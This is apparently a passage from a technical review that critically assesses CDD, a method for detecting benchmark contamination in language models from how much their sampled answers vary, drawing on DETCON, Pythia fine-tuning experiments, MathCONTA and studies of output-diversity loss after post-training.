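Dong and colleagues trained CodeLlama on HumanEval mixed with 50,000 other code samples and plotted the model's edit distances after 0, 1, 7, 14 and 20 exposures. After one exposure, the share of exact matches rose from 0.0035 to more than 20 times that. A benchmark score can rise much more slowly. In another of their experiments, the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose only from 21.9% to 25.7% after one exposure, although it reached 93% after 20.

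The 20-fold ratio is uncertain because the starting value is so small. The extended version reports an average peakedness of 0.0417 for the original CodeLlama-7B on HumanEval, apparently counting only exact copies of the greedy answer. That is 12 times the 0.0035 in the plot. Dong and colleagues don't explain the difference, which may come from how they trimmed the answers or from comparing samples with one another instead of with the greedy answer. Either could change the ratio considerably.

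The comparison also changes two things at once. The model with one exposure had trained on both HumanEval and 50,000 other code samples, while the model with no exposures had trained on neither. Isolating the effect of the leak would require a model trained only on the other code.

### Leaks in altered form

Dong and colleagues report that CDD was the only method that worked well on implicit contamination. On explicit contamination, every method improved with more exposures, and CDD's advantage was largest when there were few exposures.

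The other methods are at a disadvantage here because they look for the published solution, and the model has learned a different one. Learning a different solution can also make the published one less probable. For a second test set in the extended version, Dong and colleagues trained the models on three versions of each leaked task. Perplexity had an AUC of 0.389 on that set, so it tended to rate contaminated items as less likely to be contaminated than clean ones.

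This helps explain why perplexity did so badly on the code items in DETCON. The AUC for a contaminated group with two parts is the average of the parts' AUCs, weighted by size. If half the contaminated items were implicit, an overall AUC of 0.491 could come from 0.75 on explicit items and 0.23 on implicit ones. DETCON's overall figures are therefore weak evidence against using perplexity to detect word-for-word leaks.

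The best evidence that CDD can detect the leaked solution itself comes from the HumanEval problem about adding up numbers with at most two digits. CodeLlama mostly wrote one-line answers after training on the one-line solution and loops after training on the loop. A general effect of fine-tuning would not explain this difference. But this is only one problem, and the DETCON scores don't separate the effect of the leaked solution from that of fine-tuning in general.

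### Clean items from models without fine-tuning

Every contaminated item in DETCON comes from a model that Dong and colleagues fine-tuned, and every clean item comes from a model they did not fine-tune. If fine-tuning makes a model's answers more alike on all questions, leaked or not, CDD can score well on DETCON by detecting fine-tuning rather than contamination.

In the printed answers to the same two-digit problem, the original CodeLlama often starts with comments about edge cases or running time, and its programs range from a few lines to a long series of loops. After training on HumanEval, it writes short functions, usually with no comments. A model could pick up this style from any collection of short solutions and apply it to problems it has never seen. Shorter answers leave fewer places for two samples to differ, so peakedness could rise on those problems too.

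Studies of fine-tuning give some support to this concern. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that models' answers became less varied after fine-tuning on example answers, across several models and benchmarks. They attribute this to the neglect of rare patterns in the new data and the loss of earlier knowledge. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed Olmo 3 through its later training stages and found that which stage reduced variety most depended on the training data. The loss was in the model's weights and did not come from the format of its written reasoning.

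Fine-tuning does not always make a model's answers less varied, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) measures how often two independent answers to the same prompt coincide, which is close to the exact-match part of CDD's pairwise version. It shows that fine-tuning on a limited sample can leave a model with either less or more variety than the source of the data. With more data, the model's variety approaches that of the source. Fine-tuning on a large and varied mix of code could therefore leave answers to unleaked problems as varied as before, while training on a few uniform solutions is more likely to reduce their variety.

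A better design would leak half of a benchmark to a model and take the clean items from the other half. Sela later tested CDD with contaminated and clean items in the same fine-tuned model. If DETCON used this design, the detection rates of 65% and 96% would stay the same, but the false alarm rates of 22% and 55% could change. Auditors need the revised rates because nearly every model in public use has been fine-tuned in some way.

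### Stated limitations and the extended version

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mainly code and reasoning, and that they used LoRA instead of training all the parameters. Using LoRA may matter less than it seems for models of this size. Sela estimates that rank-8 LoRA gives a model with seven billion parameters about 4 million trainable ones, compared with 98,000 for a model with 70 million. But fine-tuning many times on a small set still differs from training on a question once in a huge pretraining corpus, and DETCON doesn't test the effect of that single exposure.

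They also concede that the four original models may have been slightly contaminated before the experiment. Ruling this out would mean training a model from scratch on data free of test questions, which they considered too expensive. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) found perfect matches, in wording or in program structure, for 12.2% of HumanEval's solutions in the Pile, a public corpus used to train the CodeGen-NL models. Some of CDD's false alarms could therefore be correct detections.

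But existing leaks on that scale would not explain most of the false alarms. If half the clean code items came from CodeGen and 12.2% of those were contaminated, about 6% of the clean labels would be wrong. Even if CDD had flagged every one of them, its false alarm rate on the remaining items would still be about 17%. On reasoning, slight contamination could not account for all the false alarms, because more than half of the clean GSM8K items would have to be contaminated.

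The extended version repeats these limitations and adds the test set with three versions of each leaked task. On this set, CDD had an accuracy of 0.696, an F1 of 0.681 and an AUC of 0.749. With classes of equal size, it therefore flagged about 65% of the contaminated items and 26% of the clean ones. The result suggests CDD can handle several variants of the same question. However, Dong and colleagues built the rest of the set as before, so the clean items again came from models they had not fine-tuned.

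CDD was also run on published models, which gives some indirect evidence about fine-tuning. This test used a stricter rule that flags a HumanEval problem only if more than 20% of the samples are exact copies of the greedy answer. It flagged 12 of the 164 problems for CodeLlama-7B, one of the models that supplied DETCON's clean items, and 22 for the version fine-tuned to follow instructions. The same kind of fine-tuning raised the number from 17 to 26 for Deepseek-Coder-6.7B and from 8 to 31 for CodeQwen1.5-7B.

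Dong and colleagues attribute the increases to implicit contamination in the instruction data. They point out that a CodeLlama version with extra training on Python solved more problems than the instruction-tuned one but had a much lower average peakedness, 0.053 compared with 0.091. This is a reasonable argument that better performance alone doesn't cause the repetition. The original model's average was 0.042, so further training need not raise peakedness much. But instruction tuning could still make answers more uniform without any contamination. Testing that would require an instruction-tuned model whose training data is known to contain no version of HumanEval.

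## Contaminated models whose answers still vary

CDD can miss contamination because a model can learn from a benchmark question without learning to repeat its solution. Training makes the leaked solution more probable, but CDD detects the change only when random samples start to match the greedy answer. Sela found that CDD did no better than guessing on one small model, even after the model had trained on each leaked question 30 times. CDD also did no better than guessing on mathematics problems that were in the models' pretraining data.

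### How a partly learned solution escapes CDD

Suppose a leaked solution has 100 tokens and the model gives each of them the same probability, p. At temperature 1, a sample copies the whole solution with probability p¹⁰⁰. The table shows how this chance changes as the model learns the solution better.

| Probability of each token | Perplexity of the solution | Chance that one sample is an exact copy | Chance of at least one copy in 50 samples |
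|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.00 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.6% | 26% |
| 0.97 | 1.03 | 4.8% | 91% |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 37% | almost 100% |

Most of the learning in this example happens between 0.50 and 0.90, where perplexity falls from 2.00 to 1.11, but at 0.90 CDD would still almost never flag the question. Going from 0.90 to 0.97 raises the chance of a flag from 0.1% to 91%. CDD can therefore switch abruptly from missing contamination to detecting it, even if the model learns at a steady pace.

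In practice the switch happens somewhat earlier, because CDD samples at temperature 0.8 and accepts answers that are a few edits away. Real solutions also mix predictable tokens with unpredictable ones, and a single uncertain choice near the start can change the rest of the sample.

### Sela's experiments on small models

Sela used three Pythia models, with 70 million, 160 million and 410 million parameters. Pythia is a family of open models that were trained on the same data in the same way and differ only in size. Sela drew 500 problems at random from GSM8K, used 300 as ordinary training data, leaked 100 into it and kept 100 out of training as clean items. Sela split MATH the same way and divided HumanEval's 164 problems into 100 ordinary, 32 leaked and 32 clean.

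Sela added the leaked problems and their solutions to the training data in 0, 1, 5 or 10 copies. Sela then fine-tuned each model with LoRA at rank 8, with LoRA at rank 256, or by updating all parameters. Training lasted three passes over the data, and Sela repeated the GSM8K runs with 20 passes. Including these repeats, there were 144 combinations.

Contaminated and clean questions came from the same fine-tuned model, which avoids the main weakness of DETCON.

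Even the lightest leak was heavier than a typical leak in pretraining, since the model saw each leaked example three times, once in each training pass. Ten copies raise that to 30 times, but they also lengthen each pass over GSM8K from 400 training examples to 1,300, so the effect of repetition is mixed with the effect of longer training.

Sela compared CDD with perplexity, Min-k% Prob and n-gram overlap with the training data. N-gram overlap was 100% accurate in every condition because the leaked questions were in the training text, which confirms that the leaks worked. The table shows the accuracy of CDD and perplexity for the 410-million-parameter model after three passes, where guessing would score 0.50.

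| Training | Copies | GSM8K: CDD | GSM8K: perplexity | HumanEval: CDD | HumanEval: perplexity | MATH: CDD | MATH: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 10 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
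| LoRA, rank 256 | 5 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 10 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| All parameters | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| All parameters | 5 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| All parameters | 10 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.98 |

At rank 8, CDD stayed at chance on all three benchmarks, no matter how many copies Sela leaked. At rank 256 on GSM8K, its accuracy rose from 0.50 with one copy to 0.59 with five and 0.92 with ten. Perplexity's accuracy was 0.75 with one copy and 1.00 with five.

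Sela counts any accuracy over 0.55 as above chance. By that measure, CDD succeeded in 7 of the 27 conditions, perplexity in 26 and Min-k% Prob in 25. These counts are slightly too high for all three methods, because Sela fitted each threshold to the same questions used to measure accuracy. On HumanEval's 64 test questions, an accuracy of 0.56 means 36 correct verdicts, which guessing could easily produce. These effects are far too small to explain the large gaps between CDD and perplexity.

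### Nearly all the errors were misses

Sela also reports AUC for the conditions with ten copies. CDD's AUC is close to its accuracy in these conditions. On GSM8K at rank 256, for instance, the AUC is 0.93 and the accuracy is 0.92. On HumanEval with all parameters trained, both are 0.72.

This pattern fits a simple case in which every clean question has a peakedness of 0 and a share t of the contaminated questions score above 0. With a threshold just above 0, accuracy is (1 + t)/2. The AUC is t + (1 − t)/2, which is the same number. CDD's errors were therefore almost all contaminated questions that it failed to flag.

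The share of leaks that CDD caught is then twice the accuracy minus 1. On GSM8K at rank 256, CDD caught about 83% of the leaked questions with ten copies but only 18% with five. On HumanEval with ten copies and all parameters trained, it caught 14 of 32, so its accuracy of 0.72 means that it missed more than half of the leaks.

A plot of the GSM8K scores supports this reading. For the model with all its parameters trained on ten copies, the contaminated questions had an average peakedness of 0.34 and the clean ones stayed at 0. That average corresponds to 17 of 50 samples being close to the greedy answer, so most samples still differed from it by more than a few edits.

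The zeros on clean questions are also relevant to the doubts about DETCON, because fine-tuning on several hundred GSM8K problems did not make these models repeat themselves on GSM8K problems they had never seen. But models this small often get such problems wrong in many different ways, and a larger model that can solve them may repeat itself much more.

### Two problems the models had trained on

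The rank-8 answers to the problem about Martha's crayons show that a model can learn a benchmark's format without output collapse. The correct answer is 29, but the 410-million-parameter model's greedy answer was 42 and a temperature sample gave 38. Both used GSM8K's notation for intermediate calculations and its marker before the final number.

The training loss for this model fell from 2.35 to 1.26. The loss is the average negative log probability of a training token, so a typical token's probability rose from about 10% to 28%. The model learned substantially, but this probability is still far below the level at which whole solutions start to repeat.

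In another GSM8K problem, a sample contained an error but still showed memorisation. Roger buys a house for $100,000 and pays 20% down, and his parents pay 30% of the remaining balance, which leaves $56,000. After rank-256 training on ten copies, the model's greedy answer was the published solution. One temperature sample gave the down payment as $200 instead of $20,000. It then stated that 100,000 minus 200 is 80,000 and continued with the published text to the correct final answer. A model doing the arithmetic would have written 99,800. An error like this changes the text by only a few edits, so CDD can still count the sample as close to the greedy answer.

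### What pushes a model over the memorisation threshold

Sela describes a sharp memorisation threshold that a model must cross for CDD to work well, and CDD fails below it. Sela found that CDD's accuracy rose only as training loss approached zero. Even so, CDD stayed at chance in many conditions where the loss was low.

The threshold depends on several things at once. These GSM8K results all come from models that trained on ten copies:

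| Model size | Training | Trainable parameters | Passes | CDD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | All parameters | 70.4 million | 3 | 0.50 |
| 160 million | LoRA, rank 256 | 9.4 million | 3 | 0.50 |
| 160 million | All parameters | 162.3 million | 3 | 0.50 |
| 410 million | LoRA, rank 8 | 0.8 million | 3 | 0.51 |
| 410 million | LoRA, rank 8 | 0.8 million | 20 | 0.92 |
| 410 million | LoRA, rank 256 | 25.2 million | 3 | 0.92 |
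| 410 million | All parameters | 405.3 million | 3 | 0.96 |

Sela argues that the number of trainable parameters is the deciding factor, which would explain why CDD worked on the larger models that Dong and colleagues used.

Judging by the table, CDD's accuracy depends on the size of the original model and the number of training passes as well as on how many parameters are trained. Training all 162 million parameters of the middle model left CDD at chance, while training 25 million parameters of the largest one raised CDD's accuracy to 0.92. Longer training had the same effect with fewer than a million trained parameters. At rank 256 with 20 passes, accuracy rose with model size from 0.64 to 0.77 to 0.93.

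The results for MATH are harder to explain. With ten copies, CDD's accuracy was 0.83 after rank-256 training but 0.51 after training all the parameters. Its AUC in the latter case was 0.50, so a badly chosen threshold can't be the reason for the low accuracy. The same reversal occurs on HumanEval but is smaller, with accuracy falling from 0.84 to 0.72.

Sela suggests that benchmarks may differ in answer length, regularity of structure or variety of vocabulary. Such differences could explain why MATH is harder than GSM8K, but not why CDD detected leaks of the same MATH questions after only one of the two kinds of training. One possible reason is that Sela used a learning rate of 0.0002 throughout, which may not suit both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

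The MATH result may also come from a single unusual run, since Sela repeated only the LoRA experiment on GSM8K. CDD's accuracy in that experiment varied little across nine random splits of the data, at 0.502 ± 0.003 for rank 8 and 0.924 ± 0.017 for rank 256.

### Changing CDD's settings

Changing the settings did not make CDD work where it had failed. On GSM8K with ten copies, Sela varied the similarity limit α from 0.01 to 0.20, the temperature from 0.4 to 1.2 and the number of samples from 10 to 100, changing one at a time. For the largest model at rank 8, accuracy did not exceed 0.53 at any of the 14 values.

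The settings had more effect where CDD already worked. For the largest model with all its parameters trained, raising α from 0.01 to 0.20 increased CDD's accuracy from 0.91 to 0.98, while raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.2 reduced accuracy from 0.97 to 0.72. Accuracy was 0.91 with ten samples and 0.97 with 100, so most of the benefit came from the first few samples.

Sela concludes that the two smaller models stayed at chance under all settings. One possible exception is the 70-million-parameter model with all parameters trained, which reached 0.59 at temperature 0.4. Guessing on 200 questions has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, so this may be a weak signal. But trying many settings makes one lucky result more likely. Sela did not combine a low temperature with a high α, which would be the natural next test.

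### Why perplexity worked here but not on DETCON

Perplexity detected leaks almost perfectly in many of Sela's conditions, but on DETCON its AUC was only 0.491 for code and 0.699 for reasoning. The results differ largely because the two tests used perplexity differently.

Dong and colleagues measured the perplexity of the published solution, which the models in DETCON's implicit cases had not learned. Sela measured the perplexity of the question. Sela's models had trained on the exact text of the leaked questions, so they found those questions more predictable even at rank 8, where their solutions still varied.

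This choice helped perplexity, but it might not help in every audit. Some fine-tuning trains a model to predict only the responses, not the questions. Fu and colleagues give this as the reason perplexity worked better on longer stretches of fine-tuning data. On a medical dataset called RE-2012temp, its AUC was 0.63 when they used the first 50 tokens of each item, 0.95 with 100 tokens and 0.99 with 200. If a model wasn't trained to predict the question text, Sela's version of perplexity would probably perform much worse.

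The tests also set thresholds differently. Each DETCON domain mixes items from two original models and many fine-tuned versions, and a single threshold applies to all of them. Suppose a leaked item and a clean item have perplexities of 3 and 5 in one model, and 6 and 9 in another. A threshold of 4 separates them in the first model and a threshold of 7 does in the second, but no single threshold classifies all four items correctly. The pooled AUC is 0.75, because the leaked item from the second model has a higher perplexity than the clean item from the first.

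Sela fitted a separate threshold for each fine-tuned model. On DETCON, the perplexity method used a fixed setting that flagged nearly every reasoning item, although its AUC shows that the scores partly distinguished leaked items from clean ones. Auditors usually examine one model at a time, as Sela did, but they rarely have labelled questions to set a threshold with.

Sela's results are therefore good evidence that these models had learned from the leaks and that CDD missed it, but weaker evidence that perplexity would find leaks reliably in practice.

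### Leaks from pretraining

Sela warns against extending these findings to larger models or to pretraining. Mathis tested CDD on leaks from pretraining, using MathCONTA, a set of 100 mathematics problems. Half the problems appear word for word, with full solutions, in OpenWebMath, a public collection of mathematical web pages. The other half came from German textbooks not available online, from Mathis's own writing, or from posts that appeared after the models' training data ended.

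Each half contains 12 word problems, 18 problems from the AMC 8 school contest, 10 from the much harder AIME contest and 10 from an online mathematics forum. Mathis tested four models trained on OpenWebMath: DeepSeekMath-7B, Llemma-7B, OLMo-7B and OLMo-2-13B. Mathis chose each detector's settings using 70 of the problems and measured its accuracy on the other 30.

Across all four models, CDD's accuracy was 0.48, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.39 to 0.58. Min-k% Prob did best, at 0.56, but its interval of 0.48 to 0.64 also included 0.50. No detector was significantly better than guessing, and a majority vote among six of them did not help.

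Part of the reason was that CDD's scores often did not vary. For Llemma-7B and OLMo-7B, peakedness was zero on every problem, contaminated or clean, so no threshold could separate the two groups. The scores were zero even at an α of 0.3, which allows 60 edits in a 200-token answer.

Mathis's n-gram variant of CDD, which compares short continuations of the published text, produced scores above zero for these models. But its accuracy was 0.50 for Llemma-7B and 0.53 for OLMo-7B. Over all four models it was 0.48, the same as for ordinary CDD. Short continuations are easier to repeat, but in mathematics a model can often predict them from the preceding line even if it hasn't seen the solution.

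The test has only 30 problems. Under a simple binomial test, a detector would need 23 correct verdicts to differ from guessing at Mathis's significance level of about 0.01. A detector with a true accuracy of 70% would reach that score only about 28% of the time. Pooling the models gives 120 verdicts, but these aren't fully independent because they concern the same 30 problems. The results make high accuracy unlikely but can't rule out modest accuracy. The uniform zeros are stronger evidence against CDD than the accuracy figures.

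The labels are also imperfect. Mathis searched OpenWebMath for exact copies of the clean problems, which would miss reworded ones. Some of the contaminated contest problems appear in OpenWebMath several times. Neither flaw would explain why two models gave varied answers to problems that were certainly in their training data.

The models' test scores support the view that they had not memorised the solutions, in which case CDD had no memorisation to detect. They solved 28% of the contaminated problems and 20% of the clean ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. They solved none of the AIME problems and about 1% of the forum problems. Reciting solutions from the training data would have earned full marks on half of these problems, but the models almost never did so.

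### Next-token entropy as a substitute for CDD

Fu and colleagues tested the assumption behind CDD on much larger samples, in a 2025 version of their survey. They did not run CDD itself. They measured how certain a model was about each next token as it processed a text, using the entropy of the k most probable tokens:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, with the sum over the k most probable tokens

They calculated this at every position and averaged the results, with k set to 5, 15 or 25. Low entropy means that one or a few tokens dominate. If a model has memorised a text, its entropy should be low along that text, and samples should tend to follow it.

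For most datasets, the comparison used 1,000 items from the training split and 1,000 from the test split of the same source. On pretraining data, entropy was almost useless for telling the two apart. Its AUC stayed between about 0.47 and 0.54 for OLMo-2-7B on mathematical code and for Pythia models on sources such as emails, legal texts and web pages. Increasing Pythia's size from 70 million to 12 billion parameters made no clear difference.

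The results on fine-tuning data varied widely. For BioMistral-NLU, a medical model with seven billion parameters, entropy had an AUC of 0.93 on the RE-2012temp dataset and 0.95 on BioRed, but between 0.43 and 0.48 on BioASQ. For the chat model Zephyr-7B, it was about 0.54. A leak during fine-tuning can therefore leave a strong signal, but it doesn't always.

Fu and colleagues point to the much larger datasets and batches in pretraining to explain the gap between pretraining and fine-tuning. With larger batches, each item has less influence on any one update to the model. The number of passes does not explain the gap, because it was similar in both cases. In pretraining, the Pythia models went through their data about 1.5 times and OLMo-2 about twice, and the fine-tuned BioMistral-NLU also made two passes.

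Entropy is an imperfect substitute for CDD. It requires token probabilities, and it measures the model's certainty along a given text rather than how much its freely generated answers vary. A model can be certain at most positions and still produce varied answers because of a few uncertain choices. But entropy can reveal changes too small to cause output collapse, so if it doesn't differ between seen and unseen texts, CDD is unlikely to detect a difference either.

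However, the AUC can be near 0.5 even if a model has memorised a few training items. If it had memorised 2% of them and treated the rest like unseen text, the AUC would be about 0.51. Popular benchmark questions could be among that 2%, since websites copy them many times. The results of Fu and colleagues therefore suggest that CDD would miss most ordinary pretraining text, but they do not show how often it would miss a widely copied benchmark.

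### Tests on larger models

CDD has done better on fine-tuned models with about seven billion parameters than it did in Sela's work. It caught most of the leaks in DETCON, where models had trained on the leaked items up to 20 times. Its results have been much weaker in newer tests with other kinds of training.

*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies leaks during reinforcement learning. In this training, the model writes its own answers to a question and receives a reward when the final result is correct. The training does not push the model towards the wording of a published solution, so a benchmark question can leak without giving the model a solution to copy.

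They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. They added half the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests to a larger training set and kept the other half as clean items. They also used two sets of artificial logic puzzles, which ruled out exposure during pretraining. Existing detectors, including a version of CDD based on average edit distance, performed close to chance. Yihong Dong, the lead author of the original CDD paper, is a co-author.

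Tao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can make a model's answers less varied on clean questions as well as leaked ones. A detector then has trouble telling the two groups apart, even if the answers to leaked questions have become less varied. The failure in Sela's experiments has a different cause.

Fine-tuning on worked solutions can also escape detection in models that already reason at length. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that this fine-tuning raised benchmark scores sharply, while almost all of the detectors tested stayed near chance. The detectors failed partly because the models also became more confident on similar questions they had not seen.

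## Uncontaminated models whose answers hardly vary

CDD can also flag a question that the model never trained on. A model repeats itself whenever it gives nearly all the probability to one token at each step. Memorisation can cause this, but so can an easy question, a question with only one natural answer, or later training that made the model's answers more uniform on every subject. Dong and colleagues thought such repetition very unlikely without contamination, and supported this with a short calculation.

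### The odds of repeating 100 tokens

Dong and colleagues expect a capable model to give varied answers, because its vocabulary contains many tokens with similar meanings. They suppose that the tokens in an answer have an average probability of 0.95, so a second sample would repeat 100 consecutive tokens with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.0059. They call this extremely improbable and conclude that a model that keeps producing the same text has most likely memorised it.

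The chance of an exact repeat depends heavily on the probability of each token. It is 0.37 if each token has a probability of 0.99, and 0.90 at 0.999. CDD also draws 50 samples. Even if each sample has only a 0.0059 chance of repeating the greedy answer, the chance that at least one of the 50 does is about 26%, and one close sample is enough for a flag at the default threshold.

CDD samples at a temperature of 0.8, which makes repeats even more likely. The table assumes a 100-token answer and a single alternative to the greedy token at each step.

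| Token probability at temperature 1 | Exact repeat at temperature 1 | Token probability at temperature 0.8 | Exact repeat at temperature 0.8 | At least one repeat in 50 samples at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.003% | 0.940 | 0.2% | 9.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 0.975 | 8.3% | 98.7% |
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.997 | 73% | almost 100% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 0.9998 | 98% | almost 100% |

The effect is larger with several alternatives. If five tokens share the remaining 5% equally, the chance of an exact repeat at temperature 0.8 is 19% instead of 8.3%. Dong and colleagues don't say whether their 0.95 applies before or after the temperature adjustment. If it applies after, the 26% figure is correct, although CDD's allowance of up to five edits would raise it.

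A stricter threshold solves only part of the problem. If CDD required more than 20% of the samples to be exact copies, then at temperature 0.8 it would flag a clean question with token probabilities of 0.95 only about 0.2% of the time, but it would nearly always flag one with token probabilities of 0.99.

The calculation also treats every token as equally certain, whatever came before it. If 90 tokens of a 100-token answer are certain and the other ten are even choices between two options, the average probability is still 0.95, but the chance of an exact repeat falls to 0.1%. Differences between questions can raise that chance instead. If token probabilities are 0.999 on half of a benchmark's questions and 0.901 on the other half, the average is again 0.95, but the chance of an exact repeat, averaged over the questions, is 45%. A clean model can therefore repeat itself on many questions even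 when its average probability over the whole benchmark would imply that exact repeats are rare.

A model's certainty varies widely from token to token. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) calculated the entropy at more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while reasoning about AIME problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, which means the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.998. These were often word endings, fragments of code or parts of formulas. Another 20% had an entropy above 0.672, close to the 0.693 of an even choice between two tokens. Many of these were words that set the direction of the argument, such as "however" and "suppose". *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which the most certain 60% of tokens contributed almost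 nothing to the total entropy.

Whether two samples match depends mostly on how many uncertain choices the answer contains. A 100-token passage of reasoning with 20 choices between two equally likely tokens would repeat exactly in about one in a million samples. An answer of the same length in which 95 tokens have probability 0.999 and five have probability 0.8 would repeat 30% of the time. Short code and formulas can therefore easily cause a false alarm, while long written reasoning is unlikely to.

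### Questions that leave little room for variation

The simplest reason an uncontaminated model's answers may hardly vary is that the question is easy. A competent model asked for 7 times 8 may write "56" in all 50 samples, which gives a peakedness of 1. On harder questions a model makes mistakes, and its wrong answers usually differ from one another, so a more skilled model's answers can vary less because it makes fewer mistakes.

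*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measured this effect in Olmo 3. It sampled 16 answers to each question and used embeddings to measure how much their meanings differed. After supervised fine-tuning, the reasoning version of the model kept 36% of the base model's variety on GSM8K, where it was right 92% of the time, and 54% on geometry problems from MATH, where it was right 50% of the time. When the study measured only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss of variety remained on HumanEval, so nearly all of the loss there came from writing fewer wrong programs. On mathematics, 57–64% remained, so the correct solutions had also become more alike.

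Some questions have one natural answer even when they aren't trivial. A Python function that adds two numbers will usually contain `return x + y`. If each token has a probability of 0.95, a sample would repeat those four tokens 81% of the time. The average HumanEval solution has 69 tokens, so a sample would repeat it 2.9% of the time, and the chance of at least one repeat in 50 samples is 77%. The 100-token answer Dong and colleagues chose for their calculation therefore favours CDD, because longer answers are less likely to be repeated.

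The same applies to formulas. One of Sela's MATH problems defines g(x) = 2x² + 2x − 1 and asks for g(g(2)). The published one-line solution calculates g(2) = 8 + 4 − 1 = 11 and then g(11) = 242 + 22 − 1 = 263. A small model that had memorised this line kept repeating it, but a strong model could produce almost the same line by doing the algebra. But a short published solution doesn't guarantee repetition. The original CodeLlama gave varied answers to the problem about two-digit numbers, which also has a short solution.

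Multiple-choice questions are a more serious problem. Fu and colleagues warn that CDD can raise false alarms on them because the possible outputs are constrained. Suppose a model guesses at random among four letters. Each sample matches the greedy letter with probability 0.25, so the chance that none of 50 samples matches is about one in 1.8 million. CDD would flag practically every question, even though the model knew none of the answers. Requiring more than 20% exact matches would still flag about 74% of the questions. A model that knows the answer would be flagged even more readily, because its peakedness would be close to 1. Asking for an explanation before the letter lets the samples differ more, but it also changes the task.

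Fixed answer formats have a similar effect on longer texts. Suppose a benchmark asks for a 100-token report in which a template fixes 90 tokens and the model fills in the other ten. If each of those ten matches the greedy answer only half the time, and a mismatch doesn't change any other token, 62% of samples will be within five edits of the greedy answer. The instructions alone produce this high peakedness, even though the model is unsure of every token it fills in.

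### Variety lost in later training

Training after pretraining, such as instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, can make a model's answers less varied on questions unrelated to any benchmark.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the effect with a quantity they call the branching factor:

B = exp(H̄)

Here H̄ is the average entropy per token over the model's possible answers. The branching factor B is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing among at each step. It is 1 when one token has all the probability and 2 when two tokens are equally likely. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, models that had further training had branching factors two to five times lower than the base models. At the start of an answer, B could fall from 12 to 1.2.

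A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 has a branching factor of 1.22. The 0.95 in Dong and colleagues' calculation is therefore a realistic average for a model with later training. Their conclusion still doesn't follow, because how often answers repeat depends on how the model's certainty varies between questions, and because CDD takes 50 samples.

The tests also included prompts made of random characters, where the gap between base models and their later versions was widest, at about ten to one. Contamination with benchmark questions can't explain a difference on prompts like these. Even base models became more predictable as they wrote, including on random prompts. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of an answer with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again as the model continued.

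They also checked whether contamination could explain their results by comparing the branching factor with each prompt's Min-k% score. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-2-70B-Chat, prompts that scored as more familiar had less branching on several tasks. The relation was reversed for Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-13B-Chat, and weak for the remaining models. Min-k% is an unreliable sign of contamination, so these results don't rule out some effect, but they give little support to the idea that low variation usually means familiar text.

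Very little text may be needed to narrow a model's answers. In another experiment, the base version of Llama-3-70B wrote most of each answer, and a smaller instruction-tuned model supplied a single word whenever the base model was unsure. The branching factor fell well below its usual level, although the base model's weights had not changed. Yang and colleagues suggest that opening words such as "Sure" lead a model to predictable continuations that it learned in pretraining. If so, a change in style can make a model's repeated answers more alike without any training on the question.

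*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* checked for contamination more directly in Olmo 3, by searching the later training data for runs of 13 tokens that also occurred in the test sets. GSM8K was one of nine test sets with an overlap of 2% or less. Yet the average distance in meaning between answers to its questions fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final reasoning version and 0.078 in the final instruction-following version. The search would have missed reworded questions, and Spiesberger and colleagues found many of these from other benchmarks in Olmo 3's training data. But answers also became less varied on summarising and story writing, which have no single solution to memorise.

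CDD measures variety in wording, which doesn't always fall when variety in meaning does. On GSM8K, wording did become more uniform in the reasoning version: a score that counts distinct word sequences fell from 0.45 to 0.32. On story prompts, the same score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the later versions, even though the stories became much more similar in meaning, so CDD would probably not flag them.

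Reinforcement learning can also make a model's answers vary less. Tao and colleagues describe entropy collapse, a sharp fall in a model's randomness early in this training, as a common difficulty. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* found that such training mainly changed the tokens the model was already uncertain about. Two answers start to differ at these tokens, so even a small change there could have a large effect on CDD's score.

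The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on how it is done. Olmo 3's base model kept 93% of its variety in meaning when reinforcement learning was applied to it directly, without the other training stages. The full reasoning version kept 38% and the instruction-following version kept 34%. An auditor therefore can't assume that every model with later training is equally repetitive.

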